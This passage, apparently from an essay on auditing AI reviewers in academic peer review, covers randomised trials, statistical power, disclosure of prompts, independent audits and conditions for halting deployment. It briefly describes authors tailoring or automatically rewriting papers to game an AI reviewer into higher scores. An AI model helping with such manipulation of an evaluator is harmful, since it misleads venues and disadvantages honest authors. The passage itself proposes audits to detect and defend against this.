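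When AI reviews inform decisions, human reviewers should first submit their own scores and criticisms. The venue would then show them the AI review for a random half of the papers. It could compare how far scores move in each half, how much more the criticisms overlap, and whether reviewers repeat the AI's false objections. It should also measure these effects separately for human-written and AI-assisted papers, because opposite effects could cancel out in the average.

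Detecting an effect on acceptance rates requires a large trial. A change from 27% to 29% would take about 7,900 papers in each group to detect with 80% power. Even ICML's comparison of 16,877 papers under two rules had a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, because only a tenth of the papers were in the smaller group. Most journals would have to combine their data or use scores and criticisms instead of acceptance rates.

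The comparison is also harder to interpret when a venue has a fixed number of places. If AI reviews make area chairs more favourable, papers with an AI review may take places from papers without one. A trial could then find acceptance rates of 28% with an AI review and 26% without, even though giving every paper an AI review would leave the overall rate at 27%. The difference would show that AI reviews affect which papers are accepted, but it couldn't be used to predict how many the venue would accept.

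### Disclosure and independence

Baumann and colleagues argue that organisers should publish the prompts, the model versions and how they use the AI reviewer. This would let outsiders repeat the audit, but it would also help authors tailor their papers to the reviewer, which is why the AAAI organisers kept their exact prompts secret. A reasonable compromise is to give auditors everything in advance and publish the details after the decisions. Authors, reviewers and area chairs should still know from the start which reviews come from a model and what those reviews are for.

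Keeping an AI reviewer's model secret is weak protection, because authors can try the most popular models themselves. A reviewer shouldn't give scores if it is safe only while its model is secret.

Neither the company that sells the system nor the people who built it should run the audit alone. Zubeldia and colleagues tested their own reviewer, Skepthical, alongside its competitors. They sensibly froze the system the day before the astrophysics papers appeared and released their records, but they also chose which types of error to test, and these match the types that Skepthical's parts look for. Kim and colleagues also tested their own system on their own benchmark. They report that 95.5% of its criticisms were good, compared with 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. However, Stanford's system raised slightly more of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made (45.4% compared with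 42.3%), so which system looks better depends on the measure.

The venue also has an interest in the audit's outcome, since it may badly need more reviewers. Independent auditors should choose the test papers, keep them private and have the right to publish the results, including unfavourable ones.

### Results that should stop deployment

The venue should set its limits before it sees any results, and an unclear result shouldn't count as a pass. Suppose it will tolerate an own-model premium of up to 0.2 points. With 392 papers and the variances assumed above, the margin of error is ±0.14, so an estimate of 0.10 has an interval from −0.04 to +0.24. That estimate isn't significantly different from zero, but the audit hasn't ruled out a premium above 0.2.

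Limits on bias should also apply to acceptance decisions, because a small average penalty can keep many papers from being accepted, as it did in the simulation by Leysen and colleagues. They advise venues to test a reviewer on the decisions it will make, using its output as they would in practice.

Different failures call for different responses:

- If the AI reviewer favours its own model's text or AI text enough to change more decisions than the venue's limit allows, it should not give scores or recommendations.
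- If an automated rewrite moves papers over the threshold when experts see no improvement, the same restriction should apply.
- If mixed panels find fewer important problems than human ones, the venue can add an AI review but should not remove a person to make room for it.
- If reviewers in the live trial often repeat false objections, they should not see the AI review, though authors still could.
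- If the model changes during a round of reviewing, the venue should suspend it until the new version has passed.

A system that passes could start by providing one clearly labelled AI review per paper, without a score, alongside a full set of human reviews. The venue would repeat the tests every year because authors adapt what they submit. Baumann and colleagues say a research community must still decide who is responsible for a bad review and how much human oversight to give up for speed. They cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

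### Whether human review would pass

Human review has never met such a standard. Two committees often disagree on the same paper, reviewers miss most planted errors, and nobody tests new reviewers on 392 papers. Baumann and colleagues reply to this objection that human errors are spread over many people, while one model can repeat the same error on every paper. They add that nobody can show that AI is less biased than human reviewers, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality.

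The first reply is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly than a person. Testing is also more practical for a model, which can review thousands of altered papers without getting tired or remembering the originals. The second reply goes too far. Auditors can test whether changing the author's university changes the score, or whether a reviewer notices a planted contradiction, without knowing the paper's true quality. They can also give human reviewers the same papers and see who does better.

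This comparison also answers much of the objection. An AI reviewer should only have to improve the existing process without adding a serious new risk. If human reviewers would fail a test as badly as the model does, that failure alone isn't a reason to exclude the model. Waiting also has drawbacks, because authors who get careless human reviews might have been better off with AI ones.

Refusing to offer an official AI reviewer doesn't keep models out of peer review. More than a fifth of surveyed ICML reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, with prompts and models that nobody had audited. An official system might replace some of that use or add to it. Auditors could find out which by running a live trial and asking reviewers in both groups what other AI tools they had used.
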